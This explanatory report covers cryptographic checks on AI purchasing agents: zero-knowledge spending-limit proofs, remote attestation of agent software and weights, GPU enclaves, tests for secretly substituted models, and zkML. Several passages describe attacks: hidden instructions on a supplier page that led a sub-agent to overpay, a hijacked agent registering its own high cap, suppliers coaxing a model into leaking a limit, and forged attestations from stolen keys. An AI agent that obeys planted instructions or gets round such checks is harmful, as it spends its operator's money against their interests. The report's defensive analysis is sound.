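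The proof is reliable only if the code that checks it is correct. The original Bulletproofs paper recommended a way of computing the challenges that left the commitment out of the hash. A dishonest prover could then learn the challenges first, adjust the commitment to fit them, and appear to prove that an out-of-range value was in range. *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Bulletproofs* (2022) explains the attack, which was discovered by the security company Trail of Bits. The mistake was in the paper for over four years before it was corrected. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) describes the same kind of flaw in a working system, the Incognito blockchain. A wholesaler using software with this flaw would accept an €80,000 order under a €50,000 limit, and every check would appear to succeed.

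### The Proof Gateway

Gopalakrishna built the Zero-Knowledge Proof Gateway, a system that lets agents exchange such proofs. His paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and all its measurements come from one run of his published code.

The system is mainly for agents within one company. In the test case, a trading agent has to convince a risk agent that a client's order doesn't exceed $10 million, without revealing the actual amount, $7.35 million. Here the cap is public and the amount is private, the reverse of the hospital's problem. The amount is personal data about the client, and EU data protection law requires companies to process no more personal data than they need.

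The company's governance team writes the rules and signs each one, including its version number, the cap and the size of the range. Agents can't write their own rules, because a hijacked agent would simply register a very high cap and comply with it. A check then works as follows:

1. The risk agent requests a proof under a particular rule. The gateway, an ordinary program with no language model in it, checks the team's signature on the rule and issues a nonce for this request.
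2. A separate program next to the data fetches the amount, commits to it and creates the proof. The hash behind the challenges covers the nonce and the order reference, which prevents replay.
3. The gateway checks the proof and allows or refuses the order.
4. The gateway adds the result to a log, along with the commitment and a hash of the proof. Each log entry includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. The amount itself never enters the log.

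The trading agent can't prepare proofs for later orders in advance, because it doesn't have the gateway's future nonces. Neither MCP nor A2A has a field for a proof. Gopalakrishna added one to both, and his gateway rejects any order without a proof. His extension isn't a standard, so a wholesaler's software would not recognise it today.

He measured the proofs on one virtual processor:

| Proof | Size | Time to create | Time to check |
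|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit range, Bulletproofs | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms |
| One 64-bit range, Bulletproofs | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms |
| One 32-bit range, digit by digit in Python | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| Sixteen 64-bit ranges, one combined proof | 928 bytes | about 173 ms | 13.7 ms |
| Sixteen 64-bit ranges, separate proofs | 10,752 bytes | about 184 ms (16 × 11.5) | 28.5 ms |

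Combining sixteen proofs makes them 11.6 times smaller and halves the time to check them, but it barely reduces the work of creating them. Combining proofs would suit a hospital that sends a batch of orders overnight. The gap between the two 32-bit methods is partly due to Python, which is much slower than the Rust code Gopalakrishna used for Bulletproofs.

The threshold check in the test case needs two ranges, so it should take longer than the 6.2 milliseconds given in the abstract, which is the time for one. The trading agent has to prove that the order is no larger than the cap and that it isn't negative, since an order for −$1 is below any cap. One proof that covers two 32-bit ranges should take about as long as a proof for one 64-bit range, or roughly 11.5 milliseconds to create and 1.8 to check. The hospital's case needs only one range, because the wholesaler can see the order amount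 and the hospital has signed the limit. In both cases the proof takes far less time than a typical reply from a language model.

Gopalakrishna also ran eleven adversarial experiments, and the system behaved correctly in all of them. The trading agent couldn't get a proof for a $12.5 million order. The gateway rejected replayed proofs, proofs with one altered bit or two swapped commitments, and rules that the governance team hadn't signed. It also detected an edited log entry. In another experiment, a dishonest prover used 2 as a "binary digit" and made 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof that it was 0 or 1, all of which failed. He rightly calls this a sanity check, since 2,000 random guesses would fail against almost any scheme. The reason to trust the proofs is the mathematics behind them, provided the code implements it correctly.

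A company with a gateway still has to decide who writes the rules, how to introduce new versions of them, and whether to block an order or send it to a person when a proof fails. Gopalakrishna leaves these questions open. The method also covers only rules that reduce to arithmetic, such as limits and lists of approved suppliers, not rules that need judgement.

### Two other designs

Adapala and Alugubelly (2025) proposed in *The Aegis Protocol* that agents prove compliance with a policy before acting. They combine DIDs, quantum-resistant encryption and Halo2, a proof system that can handle many kinds of rule. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) want a proof to show that a specific request from a specific agent satisfies a policy, even if some facts behind the decision are private.

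| System | What the agent proves | Time to create | Time to check | Origin of the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof Gateway | A hidden number lies in a range | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms | Measured, with the programs already running |
| Aegis | An action complies with an access rule | 2.79 s | Not reported | Simulated |
| Cryptographically verifiable authorization | A particular agent's plan satisfies a policy | 351.9 ms | 309.4 ms | Measured over 20 runs, including the start of the program each time |

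The Aegis figure is an assumed value, not a measurement. Adapala and Alugubelly had trouble building the cryptographic software, so they simulated 1,000 agents and drew each proof's duration from a probability distribution whose median they had set to about 2.79 seconds. The median in the simulation was also 2.79 seconds. They then varied the distribution by 20% in each direction and got medians of 2.71 and 2.88 seconds. Changing the durations themselves by 20% would have given about 2.2 and 3.3 seconds, so it is unclear what they varied.

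None of the 20,000 simulated attacks on Aegis succeeded, but the attackers never changed tactics and no real proof system was running. The paper's sample rule also doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. It requires an agent's clearance level to be at least as high as the data's classification, but both numbers are public, so a verifier could compare them directly.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a working prototype. Its proof is 805 bytes long and covers a secret held by the agent, a hash of the agent's plan, and private attributes that must satisfy a fixed policy. The prototype's times can't be compared directly with Gopalakrishna's, because program startup probably accounts for much of them. The prototype uses Groth16, a proof system that needs a trusted setup. Changing the policy requires rebuilding the circuit, whereas the hospital can change its limit just by signing a new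 commitment.

The published circuit has only 531 constraints, or elementary equations. That seems too few to check a SHA-256 hash inside the proof, which normally takes tens of thousands. The prototype probably hashes the plan outside the proof. If so, the proof doesn't establish that the hashed plan is the one that satisfied the policy. No independent expert has audited the circuit.

The paper is more useful for distinguishing between authorising a request and executing it. An agent could prove that one plan is permitted and then carry out another, or circumstances could change between the check and the action. The glove order mostly avoids this problem because the wholesaler checks the proof and then fills the same order. The problem is more serious if one system approves a payment and another sends it.

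More general proofs can be much slower than the ones in the table. They take seconds to minutes, according to an engineering post by American Express (2026), which suggests that an agent could prepare them between messages in a negotiation. The hospital's proof takes milliseconds because it only has to show that one number lies in a range.

### When the number itself is false

A valid proof is useless if it is about a false number. Suppose the wholesaler also wants evidence that the hospital has at least €200,000 in the bank. The agent looks up the balance and finds €90,000, but commits to €500,000 and proves that this is more than €200,000. The proof is valid because it concerns only the committed number, which nothing connects to the bank's records. Source integrity means that the two match. Gopalakrishna considers the lack of it a bigger obstacle than the resources needed to create proofs.

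The spending limit is an easier case. The hospital sets the limit and signs the commitment, so the commitment has no outside record to contradict. But the commitment can go out of date. If the finance department cuts the limit to €10,000 in November, the October credential still supports a valid proof for €12,000 until the hospital revokes it.

The balance of a monthly budget changes with every order. Anonymous Credit Tokens, a draft published through the IETF (2026), describes a way to keep that balance private. An issuer signs a token for a hidden amount. To spend from it, the agent proves that the balance is large enough and reveals a one-time number, which prevents it from spending the same token again. The issuer then signs a new token for the remainder without seeing how much is left. With a budget of €200,000, the €12,000 order would leave a token for €188,000. The issuer has to take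 part in every purchase, so a hospital that issued its own tokens could just approve each order directly. The design makes more sense for a purchasing association that issues tokens to many hospitals and shouldn't learn which of them is buying.

For a fact such as the bank balance, one remedy is to keep the number away from the agent. Gopalakrishna prefers to put the program that creates the proofs next to the database, which also signs the commitment. The agent only passes the proof along, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can't substitute a different number. This works well inside one company, but an outside wholesaler can't see how the hospital has arranged its servers and has to trust the hospital's description.

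Alternatively, the source can sign the data and let the agent create the proof. The bank would give the agent the balance, the random number and a signature that covers the commitment. The agent would know the balance and could leak it but not change it. This is the best solution for the wholesaler, because it already has reason to trust the bank's signature, but it is difficult to persuade the bank to provide one.

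If the bank won't cooperate, the agent could try to prove what it saw on the bank's website. *Binding Agent ID* describes a method called zkTLS, which uses the encrypted connection between the agent and the website. The agent records the whole session and proves in zero knowledge that the server had a valid certificate and that its reply contained a certain balance, without revealing the rest of the page. But both ends of the connection share the encryption keys, so an agent that has them could encrypt a false reply and attribute it to the bank. A third party therefore has to hold part of the key during the session or watch the traffic, and the wholesaler has to trust that party.

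### Binding a proof to the program that made it

Gopalakrishna's most ambitious remedy runs the prover inside an enclave, whose hardware can sign a report of which program it is running. The next section explains how such a report, called an attestation, works. Simply sending the attestation along with the proof isn't enough, because an attacker could combine a genuine attestation from one request with a proof from another. His construction ties each to the other:

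1. The gateway issues one nonce for both the attestation and the proof.
2. The program in the enclave reads the balance and commits to it.
3. The enclave produces an attestation that contains a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the nonce and the order reference. The attestation is therefore invalid for any other commitment or request.
4. The program creates the proof and includes a hash of the attestation when it computes the challenges. The proof therefore fails with any other attestation.

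The governance team also signs the approved program's measurement, which is a hash of its code. The gateway rejects a proof if the attestation contains a different measurement, so a hijacked agent can't use its own prover.

Gopalakrishna has tested this only against a mock attestation authority. Anyone can work out the mock's signing key, so the tests show that the software performs the steps in the right order but not that it is secure. They also revealed that, in an early version, every proof failed if the team had not registered a measurement. The prover always included an attestation, but the gateway expected one only when a measurement was registered.

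Real hardware would add overhead that he hasn't measured. The attestation is several kilobytes, far larger than the proof, and the gateway has to check a chain of certificates. Every new build of the prover also has a different measurement, so the governance team has to approve each one.

An attestation also doesn't show that the program received the right data. Amazon's enclaves have no network connection of their own, so all data passes through the surrounding computer, which an attacker might control. Gopalakrishna proposes encrypting the connection from the database to the enclave. The information the program uses to recognise the genuine database has to be part of the measured code, or the attacker could redirect the program to a fake one. With both protections in place, the attacker could delay or block the data but not change it. He has specified this arrangement but not built it.

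No remedy can correct a false entry in the database. If the hospital runs the database and wants to deceive the wholesaler, it can alter the entry and then produce a valid proof from an enclave that works correctly. The wholesaler therefore needs evidence from a source that has no reason to lie. An ordinary signature from the bank is better evidence of the bank balance than a proof from an enclave at the hospital.

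### What repeated proofs reveal

A proof hides the number but not the fact that someone requested the proof. Gopalakrishna notes that the gateway, and anyone watching the network, can see which rule an agent uses, when and how often. A burst of checks against the trading cap reveals that the company is trading heavily. Twenty proofs in one morning under a rule for emergency supplies would suggest that the hospital is running short and might pay more. The hospital could send requests in batches or add dummy ones, but Gopalakrishna hasn't tested how well this works.

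A supplier can learn much more if it can choose the threshold. Suppose it guesses that the hospital's limit is a multiple of €1,000 below €128,000, which leaves 128 possibilities. It sends the agent a series of quotations and each time asks for proof that the limit covers the price.

| Quotation | Can the agent prove it? | Possible limits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| €64,000 | No | €0 to €63,000 |
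| €32,000 | Yes | €32,000 to €63,000 |
| €48,000 | Yes | €48,000 to €63,000 |
| €56,000 | No | €48,000 to €55,000 |
| €52,000 | No | €48,000 to €51,000 |
| €50,000 | Yes | €50,000 or €51,000 |
| €51,000 | No | €50,000 |

This is a binary search. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so N possibilities take about log₂ N questions. The supplier needs seven questions here, 17 to find the limit to the nearest euro, and at most 32 if it knows only that the limit is below 2³². Every proof in the series is zero-knowledge, but the supplier learns the limit by combining the statements. Several suppliers could also divide the questions and share the answers, so a cap on proofs per supplier wouldn't be enough.

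The best defence is for the wallet to create a proof only when the agent is about to place the order. A supplier with a €12,000 order then learns that the limit is at least €12,000, which it could have guessed. The wallet also mustn't reveal why an order didn't go ahead, so that the supplier can't distinguish a price above the limit from one that the hospital found too high. Ordinary code should enforce both rules, because a supplier might persuade a language model to confirm a few more amounts.

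The hospital could also allow proofs only at fixed thresholds, such as €10,000, €25,000 and €100,000. For the €12,000 order, the agent would prove that its limit is at least €25,000. A supplier could learn only that the limit is at least €25,000 but below €100,000, however many questions it asked. But the agent could no longer prove that it may place a €40,000 order, which its limit allows, because the next threshold is €100,000. Thresholds closer together would cause fewer such failures but reveal more about the limit.

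## Proving which software and model are running

A proof that the order is within the limit doesn't show which program placed it. Suppose an auditor has examined version 4.2 of the hospital's purchasing agent and found that it compares three prices before it buys and refuses to order controlled drugs. To rely on that audit, the wholesaler needs evidence for three claims:

- Version 4.2 exists, and the auditor approved it.
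- The machine that sent the order is running version 4.2.
- It is running with the model, the tools and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that the auditor examined.

The auditor's signature supports only the claim about approval. Evidence about the machine has to come from its hardware, and evidence about the model, prompt and tools depends on what the hardware measures.

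### From source code to an approved file

The auditor reads source code, but the hospital runs a file that a build system produced from it. Someone who takes over the build system can insert a back door that the auditor never sees. To make this harder, the build system can sign a record of the exact source files, the tools it used and the hash of the file it produced. The auditor then approves that hash, not just a version number, which anyone can type. Otsuka and colleagues describe two such efforts: SLSA, a framework that grades how much of a product's history outsiders can verify, and Sigstore, which developers use to sign software. Both can also cover AI models, including records of training and fine-tuning.

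A hijacked build system can still sign a false record. Reproducible builds guard against this. The developer removes everything that makes two builds of the same source differ, such as the time of day, and the auditor builds version 4.2 on a separate machine and compares the hashes. An attacker would then have to hijack both machines in the same way. Rebuilding rarely works for model weights, because repeating a large training run is very expensive and small differences in GPU arithmetic usually produce slightly different weights. The wholesaler therefore has to rely on the developer's signed record for the model.

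The developer could also give this one hospital a special version with a valid signature. A transparency log, which is a public list of released hashes, makes that visible. The developer can add entries, but nobody can remove any without being noticed. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single top hash covers the whole list. To show that version 4.2 is in a log of a million entries, the software has to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Observers compare the top hash to catch a log operator that shows different lists to different people. The log shows that everyone can see the same version, but not that the version is safe.

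### A hash in an identity document

The hospital could put the approved hash in the agent's DID document or credential. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for the model's core parameters and software version, and recommends SHA-3 hash functions. Its agent ID also has fields for the agent's tools and for how the operator may update it. Otsuka and colleagues write that including the hash makes any change to the model invalidate the agent's identity.

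That description is too strong. If the hospital installs an unexamined version, the old hash stays in the credential and every signature still passes verification. The wholesaler can't hash a file on someone else's server, and asking the agent for the hash doesn't help, because any program can copy it from the credential. The wholesaler still needs a trustworthy measurement of the running program to compare with the approved file's hash.

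SPIFFE's checks on a process can include the hash of its container image, the package that holds the program and its libraries. But the hospital's own servers make those checks, so the wholesaler has to trust the hospital's report of the result. Otsuka and colleagues write that such systems authenticate the container of an identity and not its content, such as the weights and the system prompt.

### Remote attestation step by step

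Remote attestation provides a signature from the hardware, so that the wholesaler doesn't have to rely on the operator's word. For the €12,000 order, it would work like this:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor measures the software by hashing each part before it runs.
2. The agent generates a key pair inside the enclave.
3. The wholesaler sends a fresh nonce.
4. The agent asks the processor for a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the agent's new public key. The processor signs the report with a key that never leaves the hardware.
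5. The wholesaler follows a chain of certificates from the hardware's key to the manufacturer's root key, and checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them.
6. It compares the measurement with the value that the auditor approved for version 4.2.
7. The agent signs the order with its new private key, and the wholesaler checks that signature.

The measurement in step 1 usually covers several parts, which the machine adds one at a time, for example the firmware, then the operating system, then the agent. If R is the current value and H is the hash function, loading a new part changes R to H(R ‖ H(part)), where ‖ joins two strings. A malicious program can add more values, but it can't return R to an earlier value, so it can't erase the evidence that it was loaded. Because R depends on every part loaded, the auditor has to publish the expected result for the whole sequence, not just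 the hash of the agent's file.

The nonce prevents the hospital from replaying an old report. The key prevents it from running version 4.2 in an enclave just to produce reports while an unapproved program places the orders.

Attestation reveals nothing about the code to the wholesaler except its hash, so the hospital can keep the program private. But the wholesaler has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the whole chain depends on the manufacturer's root key.

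Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, uses attestation on a large scale. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a transparency log and lets outside researchers inspect the software. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it. Users still depend on Apple because it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. But it would be hard for Apple to send one user's requests to a special version of the software without leaving a public trace.

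A smaller example is Sealed Inference, a service that runs language models on other people's hardware. According to a press release from its developer, 0G (2026), each server creates a signing key inside its enclave, binds the key to attestation reports from the processor and the GPU, and signs every reply. Customers can download and check the reports. The hardware therefore doesn't have to produce a new report for every reply, but the report may be old. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup. If the hospital's agent has been running for three months, the report shows what it loaded three months ago.

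### Extending the enclave to the GPU

Large language models usually run on GPUs, where an enclave in the main processor can't stop the machine's owner from reading or changing the weights and prompts. GPU confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the connections to it. NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements.

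The performance overhead of confidential computing depends heavily on the software and the workload. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured it on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200.

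| Measurement | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | H100 | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | H100 | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, unfavourable software or workload | B200 | 30–40% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the lower, confidential figure. The percentages in the table are based on the normal figure, as most readers would expect. Users also waited 21.8% longer for the first word from the smaller model and 27.8% longer from the larger one.

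Asad and Grunseid explain how the same hardware can lose either 1% or 40%. The processor sends the GPU many small jobs for every word the model produces, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In their test program, one step took 181 jobs. Confidential mode raised the step's time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds when the processor sent the jobs separately, but only from 2,500 to 2,589 when it recorded the whole step once and sent it as a single job. Splitting a model across several GPUs adds more time, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they exchange.

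Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small performance losses, and NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal performance is a manufacturer's best case. But the B200 comparison used one machine and changed only its confidential mode, which makes the low figure credible for well-tuned systems. Neither benchmark tested security. Wang and colleagues ran theirs with Secure Boot, a check on startup software, switched off, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the time for attestation. Even a 40% loss would hardly matter for an agent that places a few dozen orders a day, though it would matter to a provider that serves millions of users.

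### What the measurement has to include

An attested program can still load a different model or follow different instructions, so the auditor has to make sure the measurement covers everything the audit relied on.

| Part | How to include it | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Program and libraries | The processor hashes them at startup | A modified program could skip the price comparison |
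| Model weights | The measured program contains their hash and refuses to load any others | The hospital could use a cheaper or retrained model |
| System prompt | The measured configuration contains its text or hash | One added sentence could favour a particular supplier |
| Tools | The configuration lists each tool's address and public key | The agent could use a tool that the auditor never saw |
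| Update settings | The configuration forbids unmeasured downloads | The agent could pass attestation and then fetch new instructions |
| Debug mode | The hardware report states whether it is on | The operator might be able to inspect or alter the running agent |

An attestation can identify the software that is running without confirming which weights the model uses. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public registry of approved measurements for each model. Each attestation covers the question, the reply and a nonce, so nobody can attach it to another answer. The paper claims that this design ties the reply to the correct weights, but in its procedure the measured program loads the weights after it starts, so the measurement covers them only if the program also checks their hash. The performance results come from simulations, which couldn't have revealed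 such a gap.

Encryption can also tie the weights to the program. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. The model's developer encrypts the weights, and a separate service releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. This mainly protects the developer from customers copying the model, but it also gives the wholesaler evidence that the approved program received the key to the approved weights. OPAQUE has tried the exchange on real hardware, but the public test suite's 91 checks use synthetic evidence, so passing them doesn't show that a particular machine is secure.

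If the configuration contains a secret such as the €50,000 limit, the hospital should also add a long random number to the file, as it does with commitments. Otherwise, the wholesaler could find the limit by hashing guesses.

### What enters after the measurement

An agent that has started correctly then receives information that nobody measured. The main sources are:

- Prompts. A ward assistant can ask for the wrong product, or an attacker can pose as the assistant.
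- Memory. The agent might have stored a false note in September that a certain supplier needs no price comparison. If it reads the note again after a restart, the measurement is still correct.
- Retrieved text. A supplier's web page can contain hidden instructions, like the ones that made the sub-agent overpay for gloves.
- Tools on other servers. A price-comparison service can change its software overnight without affecting the agent's measurement.

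Measuring all of this would not solve the problem. A measurement that included the agent's memory would change after every order, and the auditor could not approve a new value each time. The auditor also could not approve web pages that don't exist yet. In *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, NVIDIA acknowledges that enclaves don't protect against flaws in the application itself, and obeying hidden instructions is such a flaw.

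The hospital could narrow the gap by starting the agent with an empty memory for each order, or by letting it read only notes that a person has approved. Tools could also run in enclaves and attest themselves to the agent, which is the idea behind Confidential MCP, a version of the tool protocol that OPAQUE (2026) announced in June. In August, the company announced TRACE, a format for signed records of the software that ran, the policies in force and the tools the agent used. Both announcements are press releases, and neither reports an independent test. A TRACE record could help explain a bad order afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the agent from placing one.

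### When the model runs somewhere else

So far the hospital has run the model itself. Many agents instead send each prompt to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic through an API. The agent's own program is then often small, and the hospital could easily run it in an enclave, but the model that makes the decisions runs on machines the hospital can't inspect.

The enclave can prove that the approved program asked the provider's genuine server for a named model and received a particular reply, but not that the named model produced that reply. On that point the hospital can only repeat what the provider says, even if every response includes the model's name. The wholesaler at least no longer has to trust the hospital's account of what the hospital asked for, which is useful if the wholesaler trusts the provider more than the hospital.

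*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a provider might substitute a smaller model to save money, or switch models to spread the load at busy times. The substitute might also be a quantized copy, which stores the same weights with fewer digits to save memory. In a November 2026 post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic said that users can't check whether a reply came from the promised model or from one that a routing service secretly substituted. Anthropic proposes a cryptographic proof of the model's computation, which doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The next section covers this approach.

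The large providers don't yet offer hardware evidence to ordinary API customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as of September 2026. None offered attested inference through its model API, and none certified which weights had produced a reply. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning, but the signature lets the provider recognise its own text when a customer sends it back and isn't proof for outsiders. Ansari expects that attested inference could be available within two or three years, because Amazon and Google already rent out enclaves and the providers only have to decide to build the product. The paper estimates that certificates tying each reply to specific weights could take five to ten years. 0G's claim that it signs every reply suggests that the five-to-ten-year estimate is too pessimistic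 for small services with openly available models, but the claim comes from a press release, which is weak evidence.

OpenAI has since begun a closed test of Private Inference, which processes business customers' requests in isolated hardware. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian-language article, reports that Sam Altman announced the test on 25 November 2026. As the article describes it, Private Inference is meant to keep requests and replies confidential. OpenAI could do that without telling customers which weights are running, so the test is not evidence that any large provider attests the weights it runs.

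A hospital that needs this evidence now could rent an enclave with a GPU and run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and hash. It would have to maintain the system itself and couldn't use the providers' best closed models.

### Detecting a silent substitution

Customers can test a provider from outside by looking for statistical differences in its replies. Cai and colleagues found that simple tests are easy to defeat. Earlier researchers had trained a classifier that could tell model families apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish a model from its quantized copy, accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than chance.

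Asking a model for its name is no better. The models usually gave their family and developer correctly, but not their size or whether they were quantized, and a hidden instruction could make a Gemma model identify itself as Llama. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word gives stronger evidence, but not every provider reveals them.

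*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles a more realistic case, in which a provider answers only some requests with a cheaper model. The difficulty is that honest providers also use different settings. For example, they may choose a different temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. The auditor needs a copy of the promised model and proceeds as follows:

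1. The auditor sends, say, 200 different prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. The auditor's copy of the model calculates how surprising each reply is. A word with probability p has a surprise of −log p. The score z is the reply's total surprise minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation. If the expected total is 200, the standard deviation is 15 and the actual total is 260, then z = 60/15 = 4.
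3. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. This removes differences that affect all the replies together, as a provider's settings tend to.
4. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. A substitute tends to produce a few replies that the promised model finds very odd.
5. If the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce, the auditor flags the provider.

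Across 26 services that appeared to be honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and request settings. Two earlier tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, caught nothing at that rate. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

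The test sometimes missed an older release, Qwen3.6-27B, standing in for Qwen3.8-27B. Under ordinary user settings, the test caught the substitution 69% of the time when the older model came from one provider, but never when it came from the developer's own platform, even with twice as many requests. The result can therefore depend on how the provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. The study also counted services that used mild quantization as honest, so it doesn't resolve the problem that Cai and colleagues found.

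A more basic limitation is that the auditor needs the weights of the promised model. An independent auditor can download open weights but can't test a closed model this way without the developer's help. Even a perfect result would apply only to a batch of 200 replies and couldn't show which model approved the €12,000 order.

### How an enclave can fail

An attestation signature shows that someone used a genuine hardware key. An attacker who has extracted that key can use an ordinary computer to sign a report containing any measurement, and the wholesaler will see a valid certificate chain. Help Net Security makes this point about the Weight Custody Manifest, but it applies to every system based on attestation.

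In 2025, academic teams extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with relatively cheap equipment, in attacks including WireTap and TEE.fail. The TEE.fail team also showed that stolen keys could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The attackers needed physical access to the server and control of its system software, so a stranger could not carry out these attacks over the internet. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

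That reply is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring for the wholesaler, because the hospital, whose claims the wholesaler wants to check, may own the server. Some descriptions of enclaves obscure this problem. Asad and Grunseid include people with physical access among the threats that confidential computing addresses, although they don't test this, and 0G says its design makes unauthorised access physically impossible.

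The wholesaler could insist that the agent run in the data centre of a cloud company that has no stake in the order. It would then have to trust that company to guard the machines, and it would need evidence of their location, which an ordinary attestation doesn't provide. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key, but only after they learn of the theft. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* suggests asking for a cryptographic proof in a random sample of under 1% of cases, so that someone cheating with a stolen key would eventually be caught. The remaining risk seems acceptable for a €12,000 order from a known hospital, but much less so if a forged attestation could release millions of euros.

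### Every update changes the measurement

Changing a single character in the system prompt produces a new measurement. A security patch for the operating system does too, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. The wholesaler can't tell a harmless correction from a new back door, because both produce an unfamiliar hash.

Approving whole configurations quickly becomes unmanageable. If the hospital's machines use three versions of the agent, four system prompts and two versions of the firmware, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. If the hardware reports a separate measurement for each part, the auditor needs to approve only 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 values. But the auditor must then be confident that every version of the agent works safely with every prompt, which may not be true of a language model.

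Audits can also delay security patches. Suppose the developer releases an urgent patch and the auditor needs two weeks to examine it. If the hospital installs the patch immediately, its agent fails attestation and can't place orders. If the hospital waits, its agent keeps a valid approval but runs software with a known flaw. The auditor could approve small security patches in advance, if the developer signs them and publishes them in the transparency log. The wholesaler would then be relying on the developer's judgement instead of the auditor's for those two weeks.

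The wholesaler also has to accept both the old and new versions while the hospital updates its machines, and then stop accepting the old one. If it still accepted version 4.2 after researchers had found a flaw in it, an attacker could reinstall that version and pass every check. An approval should therefore have an expiry date and an entry in a revocation list, like any other credential. With 300 suppliers, a shared registry of approved measurements would save each of them from keeping its own list, but a mistake in the registry would affect them all.

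## Proving that a model's output was computed correctly

The hospital uses a second model to check each order against the purchasing rules and output "approve" or "refuse". The wholesaler wants evidence that this model approved the €12,000 order, but the hospital won't hand over the weights, because a supplier could use them to find out which orders would be approved. An enclave can supply the evidence quickly if the wholesaler trusts the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine. Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) requires neither kind of trust. The hospital publishes a commitment to the model's weights and later proves that the committed model produced a given output from a given input.

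Creating such a proof takes far longer than running the model, but the gap is shrinking fast. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. By November, Anthropic and its collaborators had released FlashProve, which proves outputs of a 400-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

### Turning a network into equations

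A language model spends most of its effort multiplying matrices. In each layer, it multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products. It also applies functions that aren't simple sums, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Proof systems work in a finite field, which here means whole numbers with addition and multiplication modulo a large prime. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual building blocks. The hospital's software would use them like this:

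1. Round the model's numbers to integers. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.374 becomes 37 and an input of 1.52 becomes 152. Their product, 5,624, stands for 0.5624, although the exact answer is 0.56848.
2. Commit to the rounded weights and publish the commitment. The hospital does this once for each version of the model.
3. Run the rounded model on the order and commit to the intermediate results.
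4. Prove that the matrix products are correct with a protocol called sumcheck, and handle the other functions with lookup tables.
5. Combine these steps into one message, using a hash in place of the wholesaler's random challenges.
6. Send the proof to the wholesaler, which checks it against the published commitment, the order and the approval.

As with hidden spending limits, arithmetic modulo a prime wraps round, so a false equation can appear to hold. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 540 million, which is below the prime, but a dishonest prover could exploit any equation whose sides might exceed it. *Sable* therefore limits the size of every number in every equation.

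### Sumcheck with four products

Suppose one step of the approval model multiplies the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 by the inputs 1, 0, 2 and 3. The hospital correctly claims that the products add up to 19 (1 + 0 + 6 + 12). The wholesaler can't repeat the calculation, because it doesn't have the weights. Even if it did, repeating the calculation for a real model would involve billions of them.

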